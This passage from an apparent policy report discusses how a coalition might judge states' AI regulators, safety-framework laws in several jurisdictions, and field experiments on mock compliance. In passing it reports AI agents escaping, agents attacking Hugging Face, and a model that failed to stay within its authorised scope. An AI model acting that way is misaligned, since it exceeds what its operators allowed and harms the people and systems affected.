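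Reviewers can compare the regulator's staff with its workload. Suppose one thorough evaluation takes six specialists two months, or one person-year of work. A unit with 20 specialists who spend half their time on evaluations could complete ten a year. If developers release 15 important models that year, the regulator would have to leave five untested, and reviewers should ask how it chooses which ones. The number of evaluations it can complete also depends on how many posts are filled and how long specialists stay.

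Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes the EU's slow recruitment to its rigid salary scales, since AI companies pay much more. An applicant could exempt a few technical posts from its civil service scale or hire outside experts for particular evaluations. The EU hires outside experts, and before appointing one, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, although Christoph warns that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models.

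The regulator also needs computing power that it can use for testing when it wants. Prabhakar and colleagues report that Japan's ABCI 3.0 supercomputer has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, but caution that a machine's size does not show who has access to it. A regulator with a guaranteed share of a small cluster could be better prepared than one that has to wait a long time to use a large supercomputer. In September 2026 the Commission was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the German outlet Heise.

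Finally, reviewers should check the regulator's access to unreleased models. The applicant should list each model its officials tested before release, how many days they had, and whether they could examine the model's internals or only send it questions. Officials who have only three days with an online interface are unlikely to find a capability that the developer missed.

### What the AI Office did in its first four months

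The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. These requests concern copyright more than safety, but they show that the office keeps track of companies that ignore it.

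It is less clear whether companies had to answer the requests. Mondaq calls them legally binding, and Virkkunen had told parliament that answering would become mandatory in August. But Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and the EU's separate rules for AI systems do not require a company to answer a simple request. For models, according to tportal, the Act provides for fines on companies that refuse. A coalition that wants to count binding requests should ask to see one and its legal basis, and find out what happened to companies that did not reply.

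By November, the office had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each about the summer's incidents. In the second, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither company had received a penalty.

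### South Korea, China and California

Three other systems divide the work differently.

| Authority | Powers | Who controls it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | Can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order it to stop a violation | A minister whose department also promotes the AI industry | The government has ruled out fines for at least the first year |
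| Cyberspace Administration of China | Can require a security assessment before some services launch, and suspend a service | The Communist Party leadership; it is also the office of a party commission | Fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan in 2022, under data and security laws |
| California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | The first can sue for penalties and the second receives incident reports; SB 53 lets neither test a model or stop its release | Voters elect the Attorney General; the governor appoints the emergency office's director | The emergency office's first annual summary of incidents is due in 2027 |

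South Korea has the clearest conflict between promoting AI and enforcing the rules on it. Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister appointed in 2025, previously ran LG's AI research institute. He may understand developers better than a career official, but reviewers should find out who decides on enforcement when LG is involved.

The Didi fine, worth about $1.2 billion at the time, shows that the Cyberspace Administration will act against a large Chinese company, but not that it can judge whether a model is dangerous. A coalition also couldn't expect the agency to restrain a project that the party leadership wanted, which matters if the coalition is worried about state laboratories.

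California's Attorney General is the most independent of these officials, because the post is elected and the governor cannot dismiss its holder, but the Attorney General also has some of the weakest powers. The Office of Emergency Services normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes, so reviewers should ask who on its staff can read a developer's risk assessment and recognise what is missing.

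### What a low number of penalties means

A regulator may have issued few penalties because developers comply, because the law is new, or because the regulator is idle, so the number alone is poor evidence. Suppose a regulator oversees four developers, each with a 25% chance of a serious breach in any year, and detects and fines half of all breaches. Each developer then has an 87.5% chance of avoiding a fine that year. If the cases are independent, the chance that the regulator issues no fines that year is 0.875⁴, or about 59%.

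Over five years, the chance that the regulator issues no fines falls to about 7%, so a long record without fines would look suspicious. But if developers were more careful and each had only a 5% chance of a breach, the same regulator would have a 60% chance of issuing no fines in five years. Reviewers who don't know how often developers break the rules therefore can't tell a good regulator from an idle one by counting fines, though other records can help.

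| Evidence | Developers comply | The law is new | The regulator is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and tests | Regular, with few serious faults | Few, but increasing to a published plan | Few, with no plan |
| Faults that outsiders discover | The regulator usually knew already | Some surprise the regulator, which opens a case within weeks | They surprise the regulator, and it does nothing |
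| Warnings to developers | Developers fix the fault and the regulator checks | The first deadlines have not yet passed | Deadlines pass without consequence |
| Staff and budget | Stable | Growing | Posts stay empty or money goes unspent |

The second row is the most useful because the regulator does not control it. Journalists, researchers and former employees sometimes find a breach on their own, and reviewers can compare the date it became public with the date the regulator opened its file. Complaint and whistleblower channels, such as those the AI Office has launched, give a similar check if the applicant shows what it did with each report.

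The EU has issued no fines in large part because the law is new. Good compliance is not the reason, given the summer's well-known incidents. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the office spent the first year on support and technical dialogue, and that models placed on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but issued no fines in the first year, Christoph writes.

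The EU's critics see a more lasting weakness. Voss said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was not at the level he wanted. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and the EU must build the capacity to check them. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The record to early December looks more like a cautious start than idleness. But if the Commission still has no proceedings, binding commitments or evaluations to show by the end of 2027, it will find it harder to excuse this by saying the law is new.

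A regulator can change a developer's conduct without fining it. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the Commission can make a developer's promises legally binding and close the case. A coalition reviewing a regulator's record should count such commitments if the regulator checks that the developer keeps them.

### States with no frontier developer

A small state with no frontier developer can offer records from related fields, without which the coalition might have to rate it "untested". Its bank supervisor, nuclear regulator or data protection authority may have penalised a well-connected company, and its customs service may have stopped illegal exports. These cases provide some evidence about whether officials can act against powerful interests, but not about whether they understand AI.

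The state could show technical skill by evaluating a model whose weights are public and letting the coalition's experts repeat the evaluation. It could also list its large data centres and account for the advanced chips in them, which is the part of frontier oversight most relevant to a state that hosts computers for others.

Pooled inspectors can supply much of the remaining expertise. The EU's AI Office already supervises general-purpose models for all 27 member states. Those states can also ask the EU's scientific panel for help with their own duties, and EU rules require the AI Office to handle their requests promptly. The World Internet Conference similarly recommends that countries share evaluation tools, methods and case studies.

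Borrowed inspectors have no legal authority in the applicant state, so its law would have to give them the same access as domestic officials, and a domestic body would have to be able to act on their findings within days. The government also shouldn't be able to choose the inspectors or delay their visit. A shared pool of inspectors can run short when states need it most, because one faulty model could cause trouble in several countries in the same week. The coalition would have to keep spare staff or agree in advance which states to help first.

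### Whether capacity tests favour rich states

The argument against capacity tests is that they measure wealth. The European Commission has the resources of 27 countries behind it and still struggles to hire a few dozen specialists. If it can't match the salaries at AI companies, a country with a hundredth of its budget can't either. A coalition that required every member to have its own evaluation unit would probably admit only rich states, and the others would reasonably see its standards as a way to keep them out.

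One way to judge a regulator's capacity is to compare it with the job. A state with two large data centres and no developer needs people who can count chips, read a security report and reach the operators at night, but it doesn't need 40 model evaluators. It could borrow specialists with rarer skills from a shared pool, and the coalition could help pay for them. Ten specialists at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, a tenth of the price of 1,000 advanced chips at $30,000 each. A state that buys that many chips can probably afford to hire the specialists or pay a fee to the pool.

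Giving a regulator power and independence costs much less than building its capacity. A poor country can give its regulator a right of entry and the regulator's head a fixed term, and some rich countries have done neither.

Poorer members that borrowed inspectors would still depend on people from countries whose companies compete with theirs. The EU lets a developer object to an appointed expert if it has reason to think the expert is not independent. A coalition could give states the same right and have a neutral official rule on each objection, so that a government could not use the right to keep every inspector out.

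## Reviewing the safety framework requirements on developers

California, New York and Illinois let developers write much of the standard that regulators hold them to, in their safety frameworks. Reviewers therefore have to look at what the applicant's law requires of a framework, and whether anyone outside the company can object to a weak one.

### What a framework contains

A safety framework usually has four parts:

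- Capability thresholds describe what a model would have to do before the developer treats it as dangerous, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help.
- Tests show whether a model has reached a threshold. Engineers might give it 100 hacking tasks and repeat them during training.
- Safeguards are the steps the developer takes once a model crosses the threshold, such as limiting who can use it or guarding its weights more closely.
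- Decision rules name the people who approve a release, the evidence they must see, and anyone who can overrule them.

A framework with one weak part may not restrain the developer at all. For example, if the threshold is "severe harm" and no test measures it, no model will ever be found to cross it. The World Internet Conference recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, using thresholds set in advance, and keeping the option to shut a system down. Few of the countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting what a deployed system can do.

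Reviewers should give a developer little credit for merely having a safety framework, because one is easy to produce. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has put a template into the public domain, the *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025). It combines sample text with blank sections, and METR does not present it as an ideal. A later version has headings for risk culture, record keeping and a log of changes, and marks which parts come from EU requirements. A developer in an applicant state could turn this into a respectable document within days.

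### Five ways to require a framework

States can impose five duties, listed here from the least to the most constraining:

1. The developer publishes a framework. Outsiders can compare it with others and criticise it, but it may promise almost nothing.
2. The developer follows its framework. Breaking a promise becomes an offence, although the developer still chooses what to promise.
3. An independent auditor checks whether the developer followed it, so the developer is no longer the only judge of its own conduct.
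4. The framework meets a minimum standard that the developer cannot write its way around.
5. A regulator approves the framework, and can reject it before the developer releases a model.

Whether audits or minimum standards should come first is debatable. Developers may ignore a minimum that nobody checks, but an audit of a weak promise only shows whether the developer kept it. The minimum must also be more than a list of topics. If a law only requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds, the developer can still set them wherever it likes.

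### What California, New York and Illinois require

According to AGORA's copy, SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use. The developer must review it at least once a year and, after a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

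California's Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, unless the statement was made reasonably and in good faith. Developers may redact the published text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the redacted information for five years, but the law does not require them to routinely show it to the state.

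New York's duty is almost the same. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, whereas California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may also consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. If the office wrote a rule on how much detail is enough, "in detail" could become a real difference between the two states. Without such a rule, a court would have to decide how much detail the law requires.

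Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework duty and the audits both begin on 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before it must arrange an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a possible move from disclosure towards third-party verification.

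The auditor must know how to audit and have worked with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. However, the developer chooses the auditor and pays for a new audit every year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, and other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may insist that the auditor read this material on the premises without copying it or taking notes. That protects secrets but makes a disputed finding harder to prove. The final report covers whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and its internal controls.

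Illinois officials might never see the full audit report. The developer sends them a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and if they ask for access, they again get a redacted version. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have thought that officials might sometimes have one. A coalition should ask an applicant for a clear right to the full text.

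Under the version of the bill that the Senate passed, skipping the audit is in itself a violation, and so is a developer's failure to follow its own framework (Illinois General Assembly).

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU asks for much more detail, but in a document that developers choose whether to sign. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to developers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones on the EU market. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework containing the following:

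- the points during a model's life at which they will run lighter tests, with reasons for choosing them
- criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, divided into tiers, and the safeguards each tier would need
- an estimate of when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, and by what process
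- who in the company is responsible for managing risk
- how they will update the framework

The estimates would be especially useful to a coalition, because members could use them to anticipate a dangerous capability before any model has it. The item about governments is weaker than it looks, because a developer can satisfy it by writing that no government has any influence.

Before placing a model on the market, signatories must run a full risk assessment and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. Under the fourth of the chapter's ten commitments, as listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, they must base their decision to proceed on whether the risk is acceptable. At least once a year, they assess whether the framework is still adequate and list any times they did not follow it, with reasons. Developers carry out this yearly assessment themselves, so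 it is not a substitute for an Illinois audit.

The developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of that confirmation. At worst, the office would therefore have about a week to read the framework before release, which is enough time to spot a missing threshold but not to test whether the stated thresholds are sensible.

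CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that might shape expectations worldwide. The EU AI Act is binding, and signing the Code is one way for developers to show that they comply with it. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, and developers that do not sign must show compliance another way. Prabhakar and colleagues warn that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute but carry no penalty. Reviewers should ask what has happened to developers that refused to sign the Code, because those cases would show how much of its detail is compulsory in practice.

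| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | On signing; the Act's model duties have applied since August 2025 |
| What the public sees | Framework with redactions | Framework with redactions | Framework and audit report with redactions | Summary where necessary |
| What the regulator sees | Public version | Public version, unless the office requires more | Public version and redacted audit report | Full framework and model reports |
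| Duty to follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories |
| Yearly check | Developer's review | Developer's review | Independent audit | Developer's assessment |
| Minimum content | Ten topics | Ten topics "in detail" | Ten topics | Detailed list, to a "state-of-the-art" standard |
| Approval before use | No | No | No | No |

### A standard the developer can rewrite

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards before the release of any model that completes more than half of the tasks in a 100-task hacking test. A new model completes 56. The developer can delay the release or add the safeguards, but it can also raise the threshold to 60%. Or it can decide that 12 of the tasks the model completed were unrealistic and remove them from the test. The model has then completed 44 of 88 tasks, which is exactly half, so the developer can release it without adding safeguards or changing the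 threshold.

In California, raising the threshold would probably count as a material change, although SB 53 does not define the term. If the developer made the change on 1 March and released the model on 3 March, its justification would not be due until 31 March. The Attorney General might argue that the old framework bound the developer until it published the new one, but the law does not settle this. Removing the 12 tasks might not count as a change at all if the framework leaves the choice of tasks to the developer. Only someone who compared the original test results with the published summary would notice the removal.

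Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the pledge in earlier versions to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports. These may tell outsiders more about the company's risks, but a risk report does not commit the company to stop development.

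A company can put its strongest promises in a voluntary policy and file a more cautious document to satisfy the law, so reviewers should ask which document the law requires the developer to follow. If a developer made Anthropic's change to its own legally required framework, the regulator's options would depend on the jurisdiction.

Under SB 53, California could object if a developer failed to publish or justify a change to its safety framework, but not because the new version was weaker. The law doesn't say what counts as a good justification, so it would probably be enough for the developer to say that its competitors would otherwise overtake it.

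New York will be in nearly the same position from 2027. Its office might require developers to explain such changes in more detail. A rule banning them would be easy to challenge, because the law sets no minimum that the new version would breach.

From 2028, an auditor in Illinois would check whether a developer that changed its safety framework had published and justified the change. The audit measures compliance with the Act, and the Act lets developers weaken their frameworks, so a developer could drop its pledge to pause and still receive a clean report.

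The EU has the strongest grounds for objecting. The AI Office would receive the new text in full, with a log of how and why it had changed. The office could not veto the document, but it could argue that the framework was no longer state of the art, or that the developer was failing in its duty under the Act to reduce systemic risk, and then use its enforcement powers over the model. In February 2026 those powers were still six months from taking effect. Even now, the office would have to show that the model's risks were not under control, which is harder than showing that a company had withdrawn a promise.

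None of the four could have rejected the change simply because it removed a safeguard. An applicant's law could fill this gap by requiring, say, 60 days' notice before a developer weakens its framework, and letting the regulator object during that period. Changes that strengthen a framework could take effect immediately.

### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would score 52%.

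The gaps were similar across companies. Most did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specify a capability at which they would pause development. If these grades are fair, the EU's "state-of-the-art" requirement could be easy to meet, because a framework that combined the best of current practice would still lose almost half the marks.

The coalition has reasons not to take the percentages too literally. AI developers lack the decades of accident data that industries such as aviation and nuclear power have, so a developer that put a precise number on the chance of a catastrophe might be guessing. The grades also predate Anthropic's revision, and they measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. A company that wrote an ambitious framework and ignored it would score better than a careful company with a short one. The coalition could use such a grading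 to find missing clauses, but it would need the developer's files to learn whether the developer follows the clauses it has.

### Flexible frameworks or fixed minimums

There is a serious case for letting developers write their own frameworks. They know their models best and can revise a test in a week, whereas a legislature may take years. A threshold in a statute can go out of date, as the 10^24 operations figure in Trager and colleagues' proposal did. Developers may also train models to do well on a test they know in advance. The California legislature noted that the major developers had already created frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 made this a duty. The legislature also found that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient.

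OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. It may have done so because one standard is easier to follow than fifty, or because the standard requires little that OpenAI doesn't already do.

Fixed minimum content protects a cautious developer from rivals who take more risks, which flexible requirements cannot easily do. Anthropic's revised policy makes a pause depend on the company's lead over competitors, and a company that pauses alone may achieve little if a rival releases a similar model a month later. A legal minimum would bind every developer in the country, and a coalition's standard could do the same across its members.

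A minimum also corrects a bad incentive in laws that only require developers to follow their own frameworks. Under SB 53, a company that promises to stop at 50% on a hacking test can face a penalty if it releases a model that scores 56%, while one that promises to "take appropriate steps" could release the same model without breaking its promise. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk, so lawyers will tend to advise vague ones. If the law fixes the most important promises, developers gain less by being vague.

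The two approaches can work together. The EU Code, for example, sets out what a framework must contain but lets each developer choose and justify its own risk tiers. Developers, civil society and independent experts gave feedback during its drafting (Future of Life Institute). A coalition could make a few points compulsory and leave the rest to the developer. For each serious risk, the framework would have to set a measurable threshold, require testing against it before release, identify who can stop the release, and require the developer to give the regulator the full results. It would also have to specify what happens when the developer can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, because tests of new capabilities often give unclear results.

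The coalition might also encounter developers that already follow another country's rules. Under one bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer would count as compliant with part of the proposed law if it had a broadly similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. The enacted Illinois law instead lets developers follow an approved federal rule, as California and New York do for incident reports. Illinois allows this only if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The coalition could likewise reject any foreign framework rule that does not require independent audits.

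### Questions for the developer's files

Assessors can learn more from the history of a few releases than from the framework. They should choose the releases themselves and also include at least one model that the company used only internally.

| Question | Records to ask for | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did a test result ever delay or change a release? | Dated results, planned and actual release dates, safeguards added late | Every model came out on the planned day with the planned safeguards |
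| Who could overrule the safety team, and did they? | Decision memos, board minutes, written objections | The executive responsible for sales decided, and nobody recorded why |
| Did the regulator see the full results? | Everything the developer sent, with dates, beside the original results | The regulator got the published summary on release day |
| Which version of the framework applied? | Every version, with the date of each change | A threshold or test changed after a bad result |
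| When did the developer not follow its framework? | Yearly assessments, audit reports, staff complaints | Staff describe exceptions that the official record leaves out |

Most of these could have an innocent explanation. A developer whose releases were never late may have started testing early and fixed the problems in time. If so, its earlier test results should show those problems. A threshold may have changed because researchers found a better test, in which case assessors should ask whether the model would also have passed the old test.

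OpenAI could give a strong answer to the table's first question. In September 2026 it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Giving up a major release over a bad test result shows that OpenAI takes its tests seriously, and a coalition could reasonably count that in its favour.

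OpenAI's decision not to release the model should not count in favour of American oversight without evidence of what part any authority played. SB 53 may have had some influence, because releasing the model would have broken state law if OpenAI's framework ruled it out. But the penalty would have been trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and the company had other reasons for caution after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. If its executives had decided to release the model, California could not have used SB 53 to stop them.

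When an applicant's leading developer is careful, assessors should likewise ask what the regulator would have done if the company had chosen differently. The best evidence would be a case in which the regulator and the developer disagreed. For example, the developer might have wanted to release a model based on its own tests, but the regulator read the full results, demanded another month of testing and got it.

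## Testing whether the rules work in practice

Governments often adopt international standards but do little to apply them. In *Governing Finance* (2008), the political economist Andrew Walter studied this problem in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. The International Monetary Fund and Western governments had pressed these countries to adopt international standards for bank supervision, company accounts and corporate governance. Walter found a good deal of what he calls mock compliance, in which a government adopts a standard and claims to apply it while banks, companies and supervisors carry on much as before.

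He argues that mock compliance is most likely when foreigners press hard for a standard, real compliance would be expensive for domestic firms, and outsiders cannot easily see whether firms comply. Compliance was much better with the IMF's standard for publishing economic statistics, which cost firms almost nothing. Any investor could check whether the figures had appeared.

AI oversight is closer to bank supervision than to statistics. A government would have a strong reason to pass an oversight law if that could get it chips and models. But applying the law might delay a valuable release by the country's leading developer, and foreigners cannot watch a training run. The coalition should therefore expect some applicants to try mock compliance, in which they pass the law but don't enforce it.

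In *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008), the political scientist Jason Sharman argues that developing countries adopted laws against money laundering with little evidence that the laws would reduce crime. They did so because powerful states threatened to blacklist them, because foreign banks and investors treated the laws as a mark of respectability, and because other countries already had such laws. Passing the law was enough to achieve most of this, so a government had little to gain from spending money on enforcement.

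Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe a less deliberate version in *Building State Capability* (2017), a book about why reforms in poor countries fail. They call it isomorphic mimicry, by analogy with harmless snakes that predators avoid because they look venomous. An agency with the right name, statute and organisation chart can attract foreign money and approval whether or not it does its job, so its managers have little reason to risk changing how it works. Donors can make this worse by giving a new agency more duties than it can handle, because its staff then fall behind and concentrate on looking as if they are doing the job.

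The governments Walter describes could have applied the rules but preferred not to, while the officials in *Building State Capability* may be doing their best. Both can produce documents that look like those of a working system, so the coalition has to find out what firms and officials actually do.

### Posing as a customer

The best test of whether rules on paper work in practice comes from the market for shell companies, which hold assets or bank accounts but do no real business. Most are legal, but criminals use them to hide bribes and drug money. FATF therefore requires countries to ensure that authorities can find a company's real owner. In practice, this mostly depends on whether the firms that sell shell companies ask buyers to identify themselves. In *Global Shell Games* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2014), Sharman explains that he and two colleagues tested these firms directly because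 they were frustrated by how poorly the effect of the rules was measured.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, report that they posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each standard email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. Some consultants came from low-risk countries such as Norway, others worked in government procurement in countries with a reputation for corruption, and others worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. The researchers chose at random which firm received which email, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the customer rather than the firm.

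Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of an official photo document, and 22% asked for no identification at all. The table gives results for the international sample as shares of all emails sent. That sample included only 63 American firms.

| Customer | Firm offered a company with no identification | Firm asked for certified identification | No reply |
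|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consultant from a low-risk country | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Consultant who mentioned FATF's rule | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Consultant who offered to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Consultant who looked like a corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Consultant who looked like a terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

FATF expects firms to check riskier customers more carefully. But firms were as likely to offer an anonymous company to the apparently corrupt consultants as to the ordinary ones, and less likely to ask the apparently corrupt ones for certified documents. Firms were more wary of the supposed terrorists, though they mostly avoided them by not replying. Reminding firms of the rule made no clear difference, so ignorance was probably not the main problem. In a separate American sample, mentioning the US tax authority reduced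 offers of anonymous companies from 11.1% to 7.6%. Firms may pay more attention to an agency that can punish them than to a standard set abroad.

Some firms never replied, which could have undermined these results, since ignoring a suspicious email amounts to refusing the customer. The researchers therefore wrote to those firms again, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that message too, which suggests that suspicion explained few of the missing replies.

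### Rich countries did worse than tax havens

Findley and colleagues calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered an untraceable company. The figure was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. A later paper by some of the same researchers puts the figure for rich countries at about 10, which would be slightly below developing countries and far below tax havens. Firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered untraceable companies. American incorporation services offered them more readily than firms in any country except Kenya.

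The American result arose partly because the United States did not license the firms that sell shell companies. Many of these firms were ignoring an international standard that their own country had never properly imposed on them. Several countries that did regulate such firms had near-perfect records. Tax havens had also spent years under pressure from FATF and its leading members to tighten their laws, while the members put less pressure on one another. A coalition that tests applicants but exempts its founders could likewise end up with founders that comply less well than applicants.

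The researchers think rich countries were unwilling to enforce the rule, since poorer countries managed it. That seems right for a check as simple as asking for a passport. The poorer countries' success is weaker evidence about AI oversight, because few people anywhere can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. But some parts of AI oversight, such as finding out who is renting a large number of chips, are almost as simple as a passport check, and poverty would not be a good reason to neglect them.

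### Official grades and later experiments

FATF's grades were a poor guide to how firms behaved. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) compared the replies to 2,161 requests, sent to 1,639 firms in 176 countries, with each country's grades on three relevant Recommendations. Grades on two of the Recommendations predicted almost none of the variation in firms' behaviour, and grades on the third, which covers finding the real owners of companies, explained less than 4%.

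There are two reasons not to dismiss FATF's current evaluations on this basis. The grades came from an earlier round that mainly assessed laws, before FATF introduced separate effectiveness ratings. They also differed little between countries. On the Recommendation that covers firms selling shell companies, 70% had the lowest grade, so the grades could not predict much.

Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, used a more detailed measure of the law, built from annual records for 61 jurisdictions between 1990 and 2015. In 2010, differences in the law accounted for about 17% of the variation in how firms behaved. They call this a relatively strong relationship, but only about 20 jurisdictions had enough replies to be compared, so it may be partly due to chance. The United States was the most important exception, because its firms behaved much worse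 than its laws would suggest.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 emails. The share of emails that led to an offer that required no identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a request for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so the results are weak evidence that compliance got worse, but better evidence that a decade of new rules had not clearly improved it. Public registers of company owners were a popular reform, but registrars often accepted whatever people typed in, including an entry in the British register for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

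For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and used them to ask internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. The banks barely distinguished high-risk companies from innocuous ones, and the amount of money on offer made little difference. The researchers suggest that bank staff may simply follow a routine. An applicant state's AI regulator could likewise send every developer the same questionnaire, so the coalition should check whether the regulator treats a dangerous model differently from a harmless one.

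A coalition could also run its own test purchases. Testers might pose as a new company that wants to rent several thousand advanced chips, and see whether the data centre asks who they are and what they want to train. Or they could ask a chip dealer to ship to a buyer in a country outside the coalition. Findley and colleagues never bought a company in their experiment, because signing papers in a false name would have been a crime. The coalition would need the applicant's permission in advance, preferably from one or two senior officials outside the regulator.

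Those officials could tip off the companies. A country may also have only a few large data centres, whose managers would be suspicious of an unfamiliar customer in the months after their government applied to join. Testers could spread their enquiries over a year and make them through real companies from member states. Even so, with so few firms to test, a pass would show only that the staff who handled the enquiry were careful that day. A failure would be more informative, because if a data centre rents thousands of chips to a stranger without any checks, a smuggler could rent them too.

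### What the 24-country assessment counts as practice

The World Internet Conference tried to distinguish written rules from their implementation in its 2026 assessment of AI governance in 24 countries. The assessment used 22 indicators, divided into 130 yes-or-no questions. For questions about implementation, the researchers accepted only records of action since January 2024, such as enforcement decisions, responses to incidents or exercises, and did not count the adoption of a rule. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, and treated the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

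| Area | Share of gradings in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability, including supply chains and open models | 27% |

These percentages are shares of gradings, not of countries. There are four indicators for institutions, so 51% means about 49 of the 96 gradings were in the top two tiers.

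The most useful result for a coalition concerns control over the deployment of AI systems, where only 5 of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers. To reach them, a country needed arrangements to suspend or withdraw a system, and an authority had to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted one since 2024. The country also needed either a licensing or filing rule for risky systems, or mandatory safeguards together with published safety tests. A country where nothing dangerous had happened would fail, as would one that acted in secret, so some of the other 19 may be better prepared than they appear. Some may also have restricted a system but lacked the other arrangements, so the result doesn't show how many governments have used such a power.

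Other grades were much easier to earn. On the indicator for laws and policies, a country with any binding AI rule moves from the third tier to the second once an authority issues one decision about one AI product or just opens an investigation. A data protection authority's inquiry into a chatbot would qualify. A bill that the government has sent to parliament can count as the binding rule. For the second tier on independent verification, adoption in effect counts as implementation, because a country can reach it with a voluntary certification scheme and a written requirement for periodic reassessment, without any record that anyone has assessed a system.

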